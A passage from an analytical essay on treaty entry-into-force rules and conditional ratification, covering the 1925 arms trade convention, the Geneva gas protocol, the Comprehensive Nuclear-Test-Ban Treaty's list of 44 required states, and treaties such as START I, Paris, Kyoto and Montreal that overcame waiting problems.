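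The Labour government that took office in June 1929 decided to ratify. Britain deposited its instrument in 1930 on condition that nine states also ratified: Austria, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, Sweden and the United States. The parliamentary answer in Hansard that names these states also includes Spain among the unconditional ratifiers, so one of the nine had already met the condition.

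Britain's nine states were the eleven that Chamberlain had approached, minus France and the Netherlands, which had since ratified. This is unusually good evidence that Britain was really waiting for these states to ratify, because the government had named them years earlier and kept to the list after a change of party.

By February 1931, eleven countries had ratified and Australia had acceded, according to Hansard (1931):

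- China, Egypt, Liberia, the Netherlands, Spain and Venezuela were bound to nothing yet, but their ratifications were unconditional.
- Australia, Britain, Denmark, France and Sweden had made theirs depend on ratification by certain other powers.
- Poland had ratified with a reservation that suspended two articles of the convention for itself.

This list contradicts the earlier answer, which described every ratification, including France's, as unconditional except those of Britain and Poland. The later list is probably correct. In 1936, the American State Department asked why the French government had accepted the ratifications of the British Empire, Australia, Denmark, France and Sweden but refused the American one. These are the five conditional ratifiers in the 1931 answer. *The Ambassador in France (Straus) to the Secretary of State* reports the reply of a French Foreign Ministry official,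 who spoke of "the other countries which had ratified with reservations" and apparently did not object to France's inclusion among them.

In 1934 Anthony Eden, then a junior minister, told Parliament that there were nine effective ratifications and accessions (Hansard, 1934). The parliamentary answers identify only eight: the six unconditional ones, Poland's, and Iraq's accession in April 1934. Either another state had joined or Eden's figure included France. The first explanation seems more likely, because another state could easily have joined in three years, whereas two separate lists agree about France.

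### An American ratification that did not count

The State Department's edition of the treaty, *Arms. Supervision of international trade in arms*, dates from January 1926, but the Senate gave its consent only on 15 June 1934. Davis, the head of the American delegation to the Disarmament Conference in Geneva, had pressed for it earlier that month. He wrote in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that announcing ratification would create "a most favorable atmosphere" for American proposals on the arms trade.

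The Senate consented on the condition that the convention would not come into force for the United States until it had done so for Belgium, the British Empire, Czechoslovakia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden and the Soviet Union. A news agency telegram in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past (*Traffic in Arms*) described them as the other principal arms-producing countries. The choice made economic sense, but Germany and Japan had both left the League the year before. A February 1930 list in Hansard (1930) does not show Germany, Czechoslovakia or the Soviet Union even as signatories. The condition therefore let the American government announce a ratification that was very unlikely to bind it.

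A senator who truly feared competition from German arms makers would have written the same list, so the list does not prove that the Senate was insincere. The senators had also added a reservation about the Persian Gulf, which the State Department opposed. The State Department's *Reconsideration by the Senate of reservation attached to consent to ratification* shows American diplomats still dealing with the reservation in 1935, and the government did not send the instrument to Paris until the end of June that year.

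*The Chargé in France (Marriner) to the Secretary of State* reports that on 30 August 1935 the French Foreign Ministry replied that it could not count the American ratification among the fourteen required while its condition was unmet. Washington took this as unequal treatment, since France had received five other conditional ratifications. The official whom the embassy consulted in April 1936 said there was no difference, because France had merely taken custody of those instruments and would do the same with the American one. The League's secretariat understood the convention to require fourteen ratifications without reservation, so none of the conditional ones counted.

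Fitzmaurice later objected that a depositary would not know how to count conditional ratifications. The French ministry had found a workable answer twenty years earlier, keeping the instruments but leaving them out of the total.

Adding the ratifications of Australia, Britain, Denmark, France, Sweden and the United States to the nine effective ones of 1934 gives fifteen, or fourteen if Eden's nine already included France. Had these states ratified without conditions, the convention would have reached its threshold in 1935. It never did, and NTI's *Geneva Protocol* still describes it as a treaty that has not entered into force.

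Some of these governments would presumably not have ratified at all without the option of a condition, so the conditions were only partly to blame. But they did more harm in the arms convention than in the hours convention. France's condition on working hours affected only France, and Belgium and Greece could still apply the convention to each other. The arms convention needed fourteen ratifications, and conditional ones did not count towards that total, so Britain's condition also helped to keep the Netherlands and China from being bound.

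The British and American conditions also referred to each other. Britain was waiting for the United States to ratify, and the United States was waiting for the convention to be in force for the British Empire. This was a deadlock unless a conditional deposit counted as ratifying. Nobody had to settle whether it did, because most of the other named states never ratified. Both lists included Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Italy, Japan and Sweden. Counting the states that appeared on only one list, it would have taken twelve countries to bind both Britain and the United States.

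In 1934 the convention needed five more unconditional ratifications to enter into force, and states without an arms industry could have supplied them. The signatories that had not ratified by February 1930 included Chile, Estonia, Finland, Norway, Siam and Uruguay. These countries had few arms sales to lose, so fear of being undercut does not explain their inaction. They may have seen little point in a convention without the main exporters, or they may have disliked its terms. According to the file in the Qatar Digital Library, the Greek delegation complained during the negotiations that the draft would place smaller states under "a sort of tutelage" of the great powers that made arms. Greece is not among the signatories in the 1930 list.

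### Two treaties against gas

The arms conference also produced the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It began as part of the arms convention. On 5 May 1925, the American delegate Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. The conference's technical experts found this impracticable because the same chemicals had everyday industrial uses, as Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) recounts. Several delegations pointed out that an export ban would hurt only states that could not make gas themselves. The conference chose instead to ban the use of gas, in a separate document.

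The Geneva Protocol does not require fourteen states to join before it takes effect. It takes effect for each signatory on the date that state deposits its own ratification, according to BNB Legal's *Geneva Protocol*, and it has been in force since 8 February 1928. Zanders counts 146 parties as of April 2025.

Venezuela's ratifications show the practical difference. The League's list of March 1928 records that Venezuela ratified both the arms convention and the protocol. By ratifying the protocol, it acquired obligations towards France, which had ratified earlier. The arms convention needed fourteen ratifications to take effect and never reached that number, so Venezuela and the other states that had ratified it were never bound by it.

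According to Hansard (1929), the British government announced in November 1929 that it would ratify both the gas ban and the arms convention, which it handled in one batch with several other agreements. Its acceptance of the gas ban bound it immediately, with a reservation limiting its duties to other parties that respected the ban. Because it accepted the arms convention subject to the list of nine, that acceptance did not bind it.

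An earlier ban on gas had failed. On 6 February 1922, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States signed a treaty in Washington on submarines and noxious gases. Article 5 prohibited the use of gas in war, and the 1925 protocol largely repeated its language, including the phrase "as between themselves". The treaty needed ratification by all five signatories. The American Senate approved it without a dissenting vote, according to *Primary Documents*, but France objected to the articles on submarines and did not ratify.

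As a result, the gas ban bound nobody, although France's objection had nothing to do with gas. Zanders writes that League members wanted to extend the ban to all states in 1922, but the United States could not invite others to join a treaty that was not in force.

### The starting rule or the obligations

The rule on entry into force may explain these different outcomes. Another possible explanation is that the treaties required different things of their members, so governments would have behaved differently whatever the rule. Comparing the four treaties provides a rough test.

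| Treaty | What it restricted | When it started | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours convention, 1919 | Working time in industry | After a few ratifications | In force from 1921, but without Britain and Germany, and with France and Italy suspended |
| Washington treaty, 1922 | Submarine warfare and use of gas | After all five signatories ratified | Never in force |
| Arms convention, 1925 | The arms trade | After fourteen ratifications | Never in force |
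| Gas protocol, 1925 | Use of gas and bacteriological weapons | For each state from its own deposit | In force from 1928 |

The two gas treaties are the best evidence for the effect of the rule for entry into force, because they contained nearly the same ban. The Washington treaty of 1922 required every signatory to ratify, so France's absence kept the ban from binding the other four. Under the 1925 treaty's rule, the United States could stay out for fifty years without releasing anyone else. If the Washington treaty had used that rule, France would still have been absent, but the states that did ratify would have been bound to each other.

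The comparison is imperfect because the protocol also left out submarines. That omission removed France's reason for refusing the gas ban, and it, rather than the new rule on entry into force, probably explains why France ratified. The new rule limited the damage that any other refusal could do. The submarine rules also did better once they were separate from gas. States included them in the London naval treaty of 1930 and restated them in an agreement of November 1936, which appears in a State Department collection of documents.

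The more important difference between the gas protocol and the arms convention is in their obligations. The protocol restricted states only in war. It let them make and store gas in peacetime, and many governments reserved the right to use it against an enemy that was not a party or that used it first. A state that joined early therefore gave up very little. The arms convention would have applied to everyday trade, where similar reciprocity could not protect an exporter. Britain could not have solved its problem by requiring licences only for sales to other parties, because it feared losing customers in any country to rival suppliers.

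Applying the protocol's starting rule to the arms convention separates the two explanations. The convention would have been in force for the states that ratified unconditionally, including China, Egypt, Liberia, the Netherlands, Spain and Venezuela. It would not have bound Britain, France, Sweden or the United States, because their own conditions were still unmet. Of the twelve arms producers in Chamberlain's plan, including Britain, it would have bound only the Netherlands, Spain and possibly one more, so it would have had little influence on the trade.

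The hours convention had an easy starting rule. It entered into force early and bound a growing number of countries, but the large competitors stayed out. Such a rule lets willing states begin but does not make unwilling ones join. If the protocol had required fourteen ratifications, it would have started later, but it would evidently have reached that number, since it has 146 parties.

The evidence therefore suggests that a treaty's obligations explain which states were ready for it, and that its starting rule explains whether it bound those states. Four treaties are too few to measure either effect. Negotiators also choose the rule with the obligations in mind, as Diallo argues about thresholds in general. The delegates at Geneva may have let the gas ban start with two states because it required so little of them.

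The United States is an exception to this pattern. It signed both 1925 agreements but did not ratify the gas protocol until 1975, although the protocol could enter into force more easily and imposed lighter duties. It had ratified the arms convention forty years earlier, with a condition that kept the ratification from taking effect. Neither the rule for entry into force nor the risk of ratifying first can explain this, since the United States could have joined the protocol while reserving the right to use gas against states outside it. Entry into force also did not guarantee compliance. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, which *U.S. Ratification Failure* counts among the first breaches of the protocol.

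## The nuclear test ban treaty: thirty years of waiting for named states

Britain and the United States each listed states in their own ratifications of the arms convention, but in 1996 the negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty put a list into the treaty itself. The treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states in its Annex 2 have ratified it, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation meant to run the treaty, exists only as a preparatory commission for now.

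The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, of any size, anywhere. Seventy-one states signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (Persico, 2026) reports the 179th ratification, in July 2026. At the end of August the total was still 179 and nine listed states had not ratified, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a summary of the treaty in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the same figures for 16 November. Since only 35 of the ratifications come from listed states, the other 144 do not bring the treaty closer to entering into force.

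### Why the list has 44 names

Annex 2 covers the states that took part in the 1994 to 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010). A state with a reactor has some of the knowledge, and perhaps the material, needed to build a bomb. The criterion therefore included every state that could plausibly build one, without anyone having to decide which states to suspect.

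Britain, China and Russia in particular wanted a rule that included India, Israel and Pakistan. These three had nuclear programmes but had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and the other members renounce them. China had reason to insist, because a ban that stopped its tests but left India free to develop a bomb might have been worse for China than no ban.

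India objected that the treaty set no timetable for the five nuclear powers to disarm and let them keep improving their weapons without explosions. It also objected to the list of states that had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. India had said it would not sign, and the other negotiators then made its ratification a requirement, which would expose it to years of pressure. The talks were held in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, and ended without consensus on 9 August 1996, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts.

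Supporters instead took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India voting against. This got around India's veto over the text, but India could still block the treaty's entry into force because the text listed it among the states that had to ratify first.

### What the missing states say

A state on the list runs very little risk by ratifying first. If China deposited its ratification tomorrow, the treaty would not bind it until the other eight had done the same. As a signatory, China already has an interim obligation not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Fear of being bound alone could explain why France waited for Britain and Germany in the 1920s, but it cannot explain why a listed state withholds ratification here. A government may want to keep ratification as a bargaining chip or avoid a domestic dispute over a treaty that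 would not enter into force anyway, or it may not want the ban.

| State | Signed | What it wants first, or why it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Is not pursuing ratification |
| China | Yes | American ratification, in outside analysts' judgement |
| Russia | Yes | Equal standing with the United States |
| India | No | American ratification, and possibly Chinese |
| Pakistan | No | India's signature |
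| Egypt | Yes | Wider NPT membership and disarmament by the nuclear powers |
| Israel | Yes | Better verification and a safer region |
| Iran | Yes | Considers the treaty too weak on disarmament |
| North Korea | No | Refuses talks on limiting its arsenal |

A government was really waiting for another state if it named that state and acted once that state had ratified. The United States did not name one. President Clinton signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but the Senate refused its consent on 13 October 1999. Opponents argued that nobody could verify the treaty and that the United States could not maintain its weapons without testing, objections that did not depend on which other states had ratified.

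President Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he put a nuclear arms treaty with Russia first and never brought the test ban to a vote. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a United Nations resolution on the treaty. *Nuclear Testing*, a briefing by Mukhatzhanova and Alvira for the 2026 NPT conference, quotes the US explanation that it "is not currently pursuing CTBT ratification".

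China comes closest to having a real waiting policy. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation judged in 2010 that China was very likely to ratify after the United States did, which would make its ratification depend on a single act by a single state. But this is an American forecast, now sixteen years old, and it doesn't commit China to anything. China could still find another reason to hold back if the Senate consented.

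India's position is vaguer. Its prime minister, Manmohan Singh, indicated in late 2009 that American ratification would probably prompt movement in India, but he did not promise that India would ratify. About ten years earlier, India had told the United Nations that it would not be one of a handful of states blocking the treaty. That pledge was not tied to any named state, and India could keep it by being the last to join. Other observers thought that India needed China to ratify. Pakistan has been much clearer, saying that it will sign once India does, though it did not promise to ratify. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that the Senate's refusal gave both countries a justification for not signing.

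Together, these statements form a chain from the United States, whose government is not waiting for anyone, to China, India and Pakistan. None of the awaited states has ratified, so nobody can tell which of the others would have followed.

*The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) describes the September 2025 conference in New York on the treaty's entry into force, where Egypt, Iran and Israel all spoke. Egypt said that calling for entry into force was unviable without addressing the universality of the NPT, which in its region means Israeli membership. It also wanted the nuclear powers to meet their own disarmament duties, and called it "not only illogical but counterproductive" to put all the missing states on an equal footing. Israel complained that its neighbours had not built their monitoring stations or did not share the data,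 and accused Iran of blocking inspections by the preparatory commission. It said its decision would depend on the overall situation in the region.

Iran replied that Israel had nearly 200 warheads and that these were the greatest obstacle to a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Its older objection, like India's, is that the treaty does not do for disarmament what was originally promised.

None of the three says that it will ratify the test ban when another state does. Egypt's demand concerns a different treaty, and Israel's depends on a regional situation that no depositary could certify. By the test, the three are using the treaty to bargain over regional security more than they are waiting for other states to ratify. Israel's complaint about monitoring is the most practical of these demands, since its neighbours could finish their stations without any state ratifying a treaty.

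North Korea is the only state to have tested nuclear weapons in this century. It announced a moratorium on testing in 2018, but the Arms Control Association told the New York conference that the country has refused talks on reducing its arsenal. In late September 2026, North Korea accused Washington of trying to resume testing, according to 72news.ru's *США протестировали технологии обнаружения скрытых ядерных взрывов* (2026). The treaty cannot enter into force until North Korea ratifies it, even if the other eight holdouts do.

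### Indonesia goes ahead and Russia goes back

Indonesia ratified on 6 February 2012, although neither the United States nor China had done so. The US Senate's refusal in October 1999 evidently did not stop other listed states from joining. Of the 44 listed states, 26 had ratified by the time of the Senate vote and ten more ratified afterwards, Indonesia being the last, according to dates published by the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the treaty.

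Nine of those ten had no nuclear weapons and had already renounced them under the NPT, so the test ban added almost nothing to their obligations. Indonesia's decision shows that a listed state can ignore the American position, but it is weaker evidence that China or India could safely do the same.

Russia, the tenth, had far more at stake. It ratified on 30 June 2000, less than nine months after the Senate's vote. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira report that the Russian parliament voted in October 2023 to withdraw the ratification, and that officials cited the American failure to ratify for more than two decades. Russia wanted to "mirror" the American position. It remained a signatory, kept its national legislation on the treaty and continued to take part in the CTBTO's work.

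Fitzmaurice and Waldock would have considered Russia's ratification final. Many governments at the New York conference regretted that Russia had withdrawn it, but the current ratification totals exclude Russia, so the withdrawal has taken effect in practice.

Russia gained very little legally by withdrawing its ratification. The treaty did not bind it before 2023 and does not bind it now, and as a signatory it has the interim obligation either way. The withdrawal served as a political signal, and the missing American ratification was a convenient reason for it. If Russia's real objection had been to unequal treatment, it could have said that it would ratify again when the United States ratified. Its officials instead warned that Russia would test if the United States did.

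### What operates without entry into force

The signatories set up the preparatory commission in November 1996, and its secretariat began work in Vienna the following March. The commission's main task is to have the treaty's verification system ready when the treaty enters into force. Because a detection network takes many years to build, the commission had to begin at once, and most of the system has been running for years although the treaty is not in force.

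The network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismic stations pick up vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. At the end of 2025, CTBTO engineers had certified 293 of the stations as meeting their specifications. Another eight were complete but uncertified, and work had not begun on 13. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

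The missing states take part in the monitoring to varying degrees. China and the United States host stations, and the CTBTO certified another Chinese station in 2025. Such cooperation is easier than ratification and has its own benefits, since the data also help with earthquake and tsunami warnings. But only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed an agreement on how the commission operates in their territory, and the signatories have frozen the commission's budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027.

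National moratoria are the main restraint on nuclear testing. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT have each had one since the 1990s, and India and Pakistan since 1998. A government can end its moratorium without notice and without breaking any agreement.

The interim obligation places some legal restraint on the signatories, including the United States, China and Russia, but none on India, Pakistan or North Korea, which never signed. It is debatable whether a single test would violate the obligation. On Bradley's narrow reading it probably would not, because a state that tests today can still stop when it ratifies. But the treaty is meant to prevent the development of better weapons, and a state keeps what it learns from a test. The United States may still be bound after its 2025 statement, because "not currently" pursuing ratification is not a clear decision to stay out of the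 treaty.

Britain and France, which ratified on the same day in April 1998, could now argue that the long delay has freed them of this duty. The United States, which caused part of the delay, cannot make that argument because it has signed but not ratified.

### A suspicious event that nobody can inspect

The treaty would let its parties send inspectors to the site of a suspected test, but only after it enters into force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, described the exercise in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Teams played the inspectors, the inspected state and the states that had requested the inspection, and the organisers had planted evidence for the inspectors to find.

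In February 2026 American officials claimed that China had conducted a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. They said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 and that the signal looked like an explosion, not an earthquake or mining. They alleged that China had set off the device in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. China denied the claim and accused the United States of political manipulation.

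Floyd confirmed that the network had detected two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were well below the equivalent of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the network can identify a cause with confidence. The CTBTO cannot investigate further because the treaty's procedures for clarification and inspection are not yet available. After six years, there may also be less to find. The same limit applies to the American claims about Russia, which concern even smaller explosions.

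The dispute shows that the network gives good evidence about any test large enough to prove a new design, but poor evidence about very small ones. A government can therefore conduct a very small test with little risk of being caught, and one falsely accused of doing so has no ready way to clear itself. The United States, Russia and China would not need the treaty to monitor each other's subcritical experiments, which involve nuclear material but no self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the three countries could place radiation detectors at these experiments.

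### Threats to resume testing

In October 2025 President Trump told the Defense Department to resume nuclear weapons testing on an "equal basis" with China and Russia. It was at first unclear whether he meant explosions or missile tests. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, found that specialists agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. The United States has already conducted far more tests than China, so it would learn less than China from a general return to testing.

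By September 2026 the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year towards explosive tests. But in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, said he believed that the administration was still exploring the option. On 30 September the NNSA, which Hruby had led, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada, which it described as a non-nuclear experiment to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

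Russia has kept its threat conditional. Mikhail Ulyanov, its envoy in Vienna, said in November 2026 that Russia would have to take proportionate countermeasures if the United States or any other state carried out a nuclear test (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*). He thought it too optimistic to completely rule out a return to testing.

Meanwhile, the governments have begun to discuss some of what the treaty would have provided. Kommersant's *WSJ*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from September 2026, describes confidential talks in which American officials proposed radiation sensors and seismic instruments to check for small tests. In October, a source told CNN that China had been the first to suggest reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). China then rejected the reports of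 such talks, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China*.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They announced that their governments would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but they announced no concrete agreement on nuclear arms, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

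### Would a simpler rule have done better?

Critics can point out that the list gave a veto to 44 governments, including several that had said they did not want the treaty or were unlikely to agree with each other. With nine states missing, no single ratification would bring the treaty into force, so each government can excuse its delay by saying that its own ratification would make no difference. Each therefore faces less pressure than a lone holdout would. The outcome fits Kohnz's warning about requiring every state to ratify.

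The dates of ratification show roughly what would have happened if any 44 states could have brought the treaty into force. Slovenia's ratification on 31 August 1999 would have been the last one required, and the treaty would have taken effect in February 2000. Britain, France, Germany and Japan would have been parties from the start, and an inspectorate would have existed for a quarter of a century.

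But inspections could have covered only parties, and China would not have been one, so nobody could have sent inspectors to Lop Nor. Russia would have become bound in 2000 on its actual timetable, and Britain or France could have requested an inspection of the activities that the United States now complains about. Russia would also have had to withdraw from a treaty in force, which is a graver step than revoking a ratification that had no effect. It might not have ratified in 2000 on those terms, though, because it would have been bound while the United States remained free to test. The list let Russia ratify without that risk, but it also made the ratification worth less, because Russia was not bound by it.

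Defenders of the list have a good point, because a ban that left out the United States, China, India and Pakistan would have resembled the hours convention, in force for many states but not for the competitors that mattered most.

The treaty's supporters can also point to the testing record. Floyd counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 and fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty does not deserve all the credit, because the Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992. France and China, however, tested until 1996, the year of the treaty, and have announced no test since. India and Pakistan stopped in 1998 without having signed it. The moratoria, the monitoring network and general disapproval have all discouraged testing, and nobody can separate their effects.

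The list has probably done less harm than its critics suggest, because most of the missing states have reasons that a different rule would not have removed. Its clearest harm is that willing states have no simple way to begin without the others. In 2010, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quoted a suggestion that ratification by the United States and China would complete ratification by the five original nuclear powers and could lead states to apply the treaty provisionally, including its inspections. Russia has since withdrawn its ratification, so that plan now needs three ratifications instead of two.

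## Treaties that overcame the waiting problem

After thirty years, the test ban treaty still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs. Governments have overcome similar obstacles in at least six other cases since the 1980s, though in one they had to abandon the original treaty. The table shows who held back and how long each treaty took to enter into force after its signing or adoption.

| Treaty | Who held back | What ended the wait | Time to entry into force |
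|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No named state, but any producer could hope to gain by staying out | A fixed start date and a ban on imports from outsiders | 15 months |
| START I, 1991 | Russia, until three neighbours had renounced nuclear weapons | An exchange of instruments on one day | 3 years 4 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | American senators who wanted Russia and others to join first | A start date the Senate could not stop, with penalties for outsiders | 4 years 3 months |
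| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Russia, which could get better terms by waiting | European support for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization | 7 years 2 months |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | The two largest emitters, each wary of acting alone | A joint deposit | 11 months |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership, 2016 | The United States, whose ratification the treaty needed | A new treaty without it | Never; the replacement started after 2 years 11 months |

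### Depositing on the same day

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I treaty on 31 July 1991 to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union dissolved that December, its long-range nuclear weapons were in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In May 1992 these four states and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made all five parties to the treaty, as the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* explains. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also committed to joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons.

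Russia's parliament approved START I on 4 November 1992, on condition that Russia would not exchange instruments of ratification until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had met their Lisbon obligations, including joining the NPT. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (1996), Belarus joined the NPT in July 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994. In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament approved START I with conditions of its own, and the United States and Russia rejected that ratification, as Sokov reports. The Ukrainian parliament withdrew the conditions in February 1994, but Ukraine did not join the NPT until 5 December 1994.

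On that day, in Budapest, the five parties exchanged their instruments and START I entered into force. Russia had named three states and the act it wanted from each, and it exchanged instruments on the day the last of them complied. This is the clearest example of real waiting among the treaties considered so far. The condition was in a parliamentary resolution, not in the instrument, so legally Russia had only a policy of waiting, but the policy was public and the government could not easily change it.

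Ukraine, too, had demands. It wanted compensation, security guarantees and help with dismantling the weapons. An account reposted by Derechos Human Rights describes how the last open question, security, was settled at the Budapest meeting, where Ukraine's president handed over the accession to the NPT and the United States, Russia and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances. Ukraine therefore received the assurances as it gave up its claim to the weapons, and neither side had to act first and hope the other would follow.

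Russia's condition delayed the treaty, and the start of its seven-year schedule for reductions, by up to 25 months. The delay did less harm than it might have because the parties had begun exchanging data and carrying out inspections soon after signing. A joint ceremony can ensure that every state hands over its documents, but not that it keeps its promises afterwards. Ukraine suffered much greater harm later, when Russia broke its assurances by annexing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full invasion in 2022.

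The Paris Agreement on climate change would enter into force thirty days after at least 55 parties to the United Nations climate convention, together accounting for at least 55 per cent of global emissions, had joined. On 3 September 2016, President Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama handed their countries' instruments for joining to the United Nations Secretary-General in Hangzhou, one after the other in a single ceremony, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping, President Barack Obama of US and UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon* (2016). IISD (2016), a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, reported that this brought the total to 26 parties with 39.06 per cent of emissions, most of it from these two countries.

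The two governments had prepared for the ceremony for years. Their statement that day, reproduced in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2016), traces their cooperation on climate from a meeting in 2013 through joint statements in November 2014, September 2015 and March 2016. Neither needed much legal protection against going first, because under the threshold a country that deposited alone would not be bound until many others had joined. The benefit of acting together was mainly political, since neither president had to explain at home why his country had joined before its rival.

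Other states followed within weeks. On 21 September, 31 of them deposited their instruments at an event in New York, which raised the total to 60 parties accounting for 47.76 per cent of emissions, IISD reported. The European Union then hurried its approval. Its governments agreed on 30 September to go ahead, and the European Parliament consented on 4 October, according to the Council of the EU's *The Paris Agreement*. By the next day, 74 parties accounting for 58.82 per cent of emissions had joined, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November. Some governments may have hurried because entry into force would launch the agreement's governing body, and they wanted to be members at its first meeting.

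### Thresholds that one refusal cannot block

The Kyoto Protocol had a similar double threshold, but it counted only industrialised countries' emissions. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that together accounted for 55 per cent of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions. *Russia Agonizes over Kyoto Protocol* puts the United States' share of these emissions at 36 per cent. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol* puts Russia's at 17 per cent, but mistakenly calls it a share of global emissions.

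Blocking the Kyoto Protocol took states with more than 45 per cent of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, so neither the United States nor Russia could do it alone. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, only 64 per cent remained, and any other state with more than 9 per cent could block the treaty. Russia had almost twice that share. By 2004 more than 120 countries had ratified, but the protocol was still 11 points short of the 55 per cent it needed to enter into force.

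The Paris Agreement could have entered into force without the United States and China, the two largest emitters. After they joined, all 26 parties together accounted for 39.06 per cent of emissions, so the two countries had at most that share and the other countries had at least 60.94 per cent. If both had stayed out, though, the threshold could not have been met without the European Union, which had 12 per cent.

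The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that twelve countries signed in February 2016, had a much stricter rule. Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* gives two ways it could enter into force. All twelve countries could complete their domestic procedures, or, after two years, at least six could do so if together they had produced at least 85 per cent of the group's gross domestic product in 2013. No group could reach 85 per cent without both the United States and Japan, so either country could still block the agreement by not ratifying it.

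Inside Trade's *TPP Countries Move Toward Japanese Proposal On Entry Into Force* (2015) reported that Japan had proposed that figure. Japan presumably did not want to open its markets until it was sure of access to the American one. The rule gave Japan that assurance, but it also let the United States block the agreement for everyone. President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, before the two years were over.

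The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications from any states to enter into force, so no country could block it, but important states could be missing when it started. Less than a week before it entered into force, the United States and Russia, which both had large stockpiles of chemical weapons, had not ratified. The rule was effective because states outside the convention when it started would be at a disadvantage.

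### Penalties for staying out

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the fishing example, if Valmark joins, Norland earns 7 by staying out and 5 by joining. If members impose a penalty of 3 on outsiders, Norland earns only 4 by staying out and does better to join. The penalty turns the game into an assurance game, but it has no effect if nobody joins, because then there are no members to impose it.

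The Montreal Protocol dealt with both parts of this problem. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, which damage the ozone layer. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, it would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it by then and together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. Its parent convention also had to be in force. Otherwise, the protocol would enter into force ninety days after these conditions were met. A note in the copy of the treaty published by Qanoon (1998) confirms that they were met in time.

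Because the date was fixed, a state lost nothing by ratifying early. A government that deposited its ratification in the spring of 1988 took on its obligations on the same day as one that did so in December. In the text printed by the British foreign ministry, FCDO (1990), the first limit applied six months after the treaty took effect and held each party's consumption to its 1986 level.

Article 4 of the protocol required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force. The threshold made this ban effective. The protocol could not start until its members accounted for two-thirds of the market, so a chemical company in a non-member country would lose most of its potential customers. From 1993, members also had to count exports to non-members as their own consumption, which would make it harder for non-members to buy CFCs.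 Members could exempt a non-member that they found to be fully respecting the limits, so the ban was aimed at countries that wanted to keep selling without restrictions.

A state or group with more than a third of consumption could still have blocked the protocol. The risk of this was higher than under the Paris rule, but a lower threshold would have weakened the trade ban. If members had accounted for only a quarter of the market, an outsider could have managed without trading with them.

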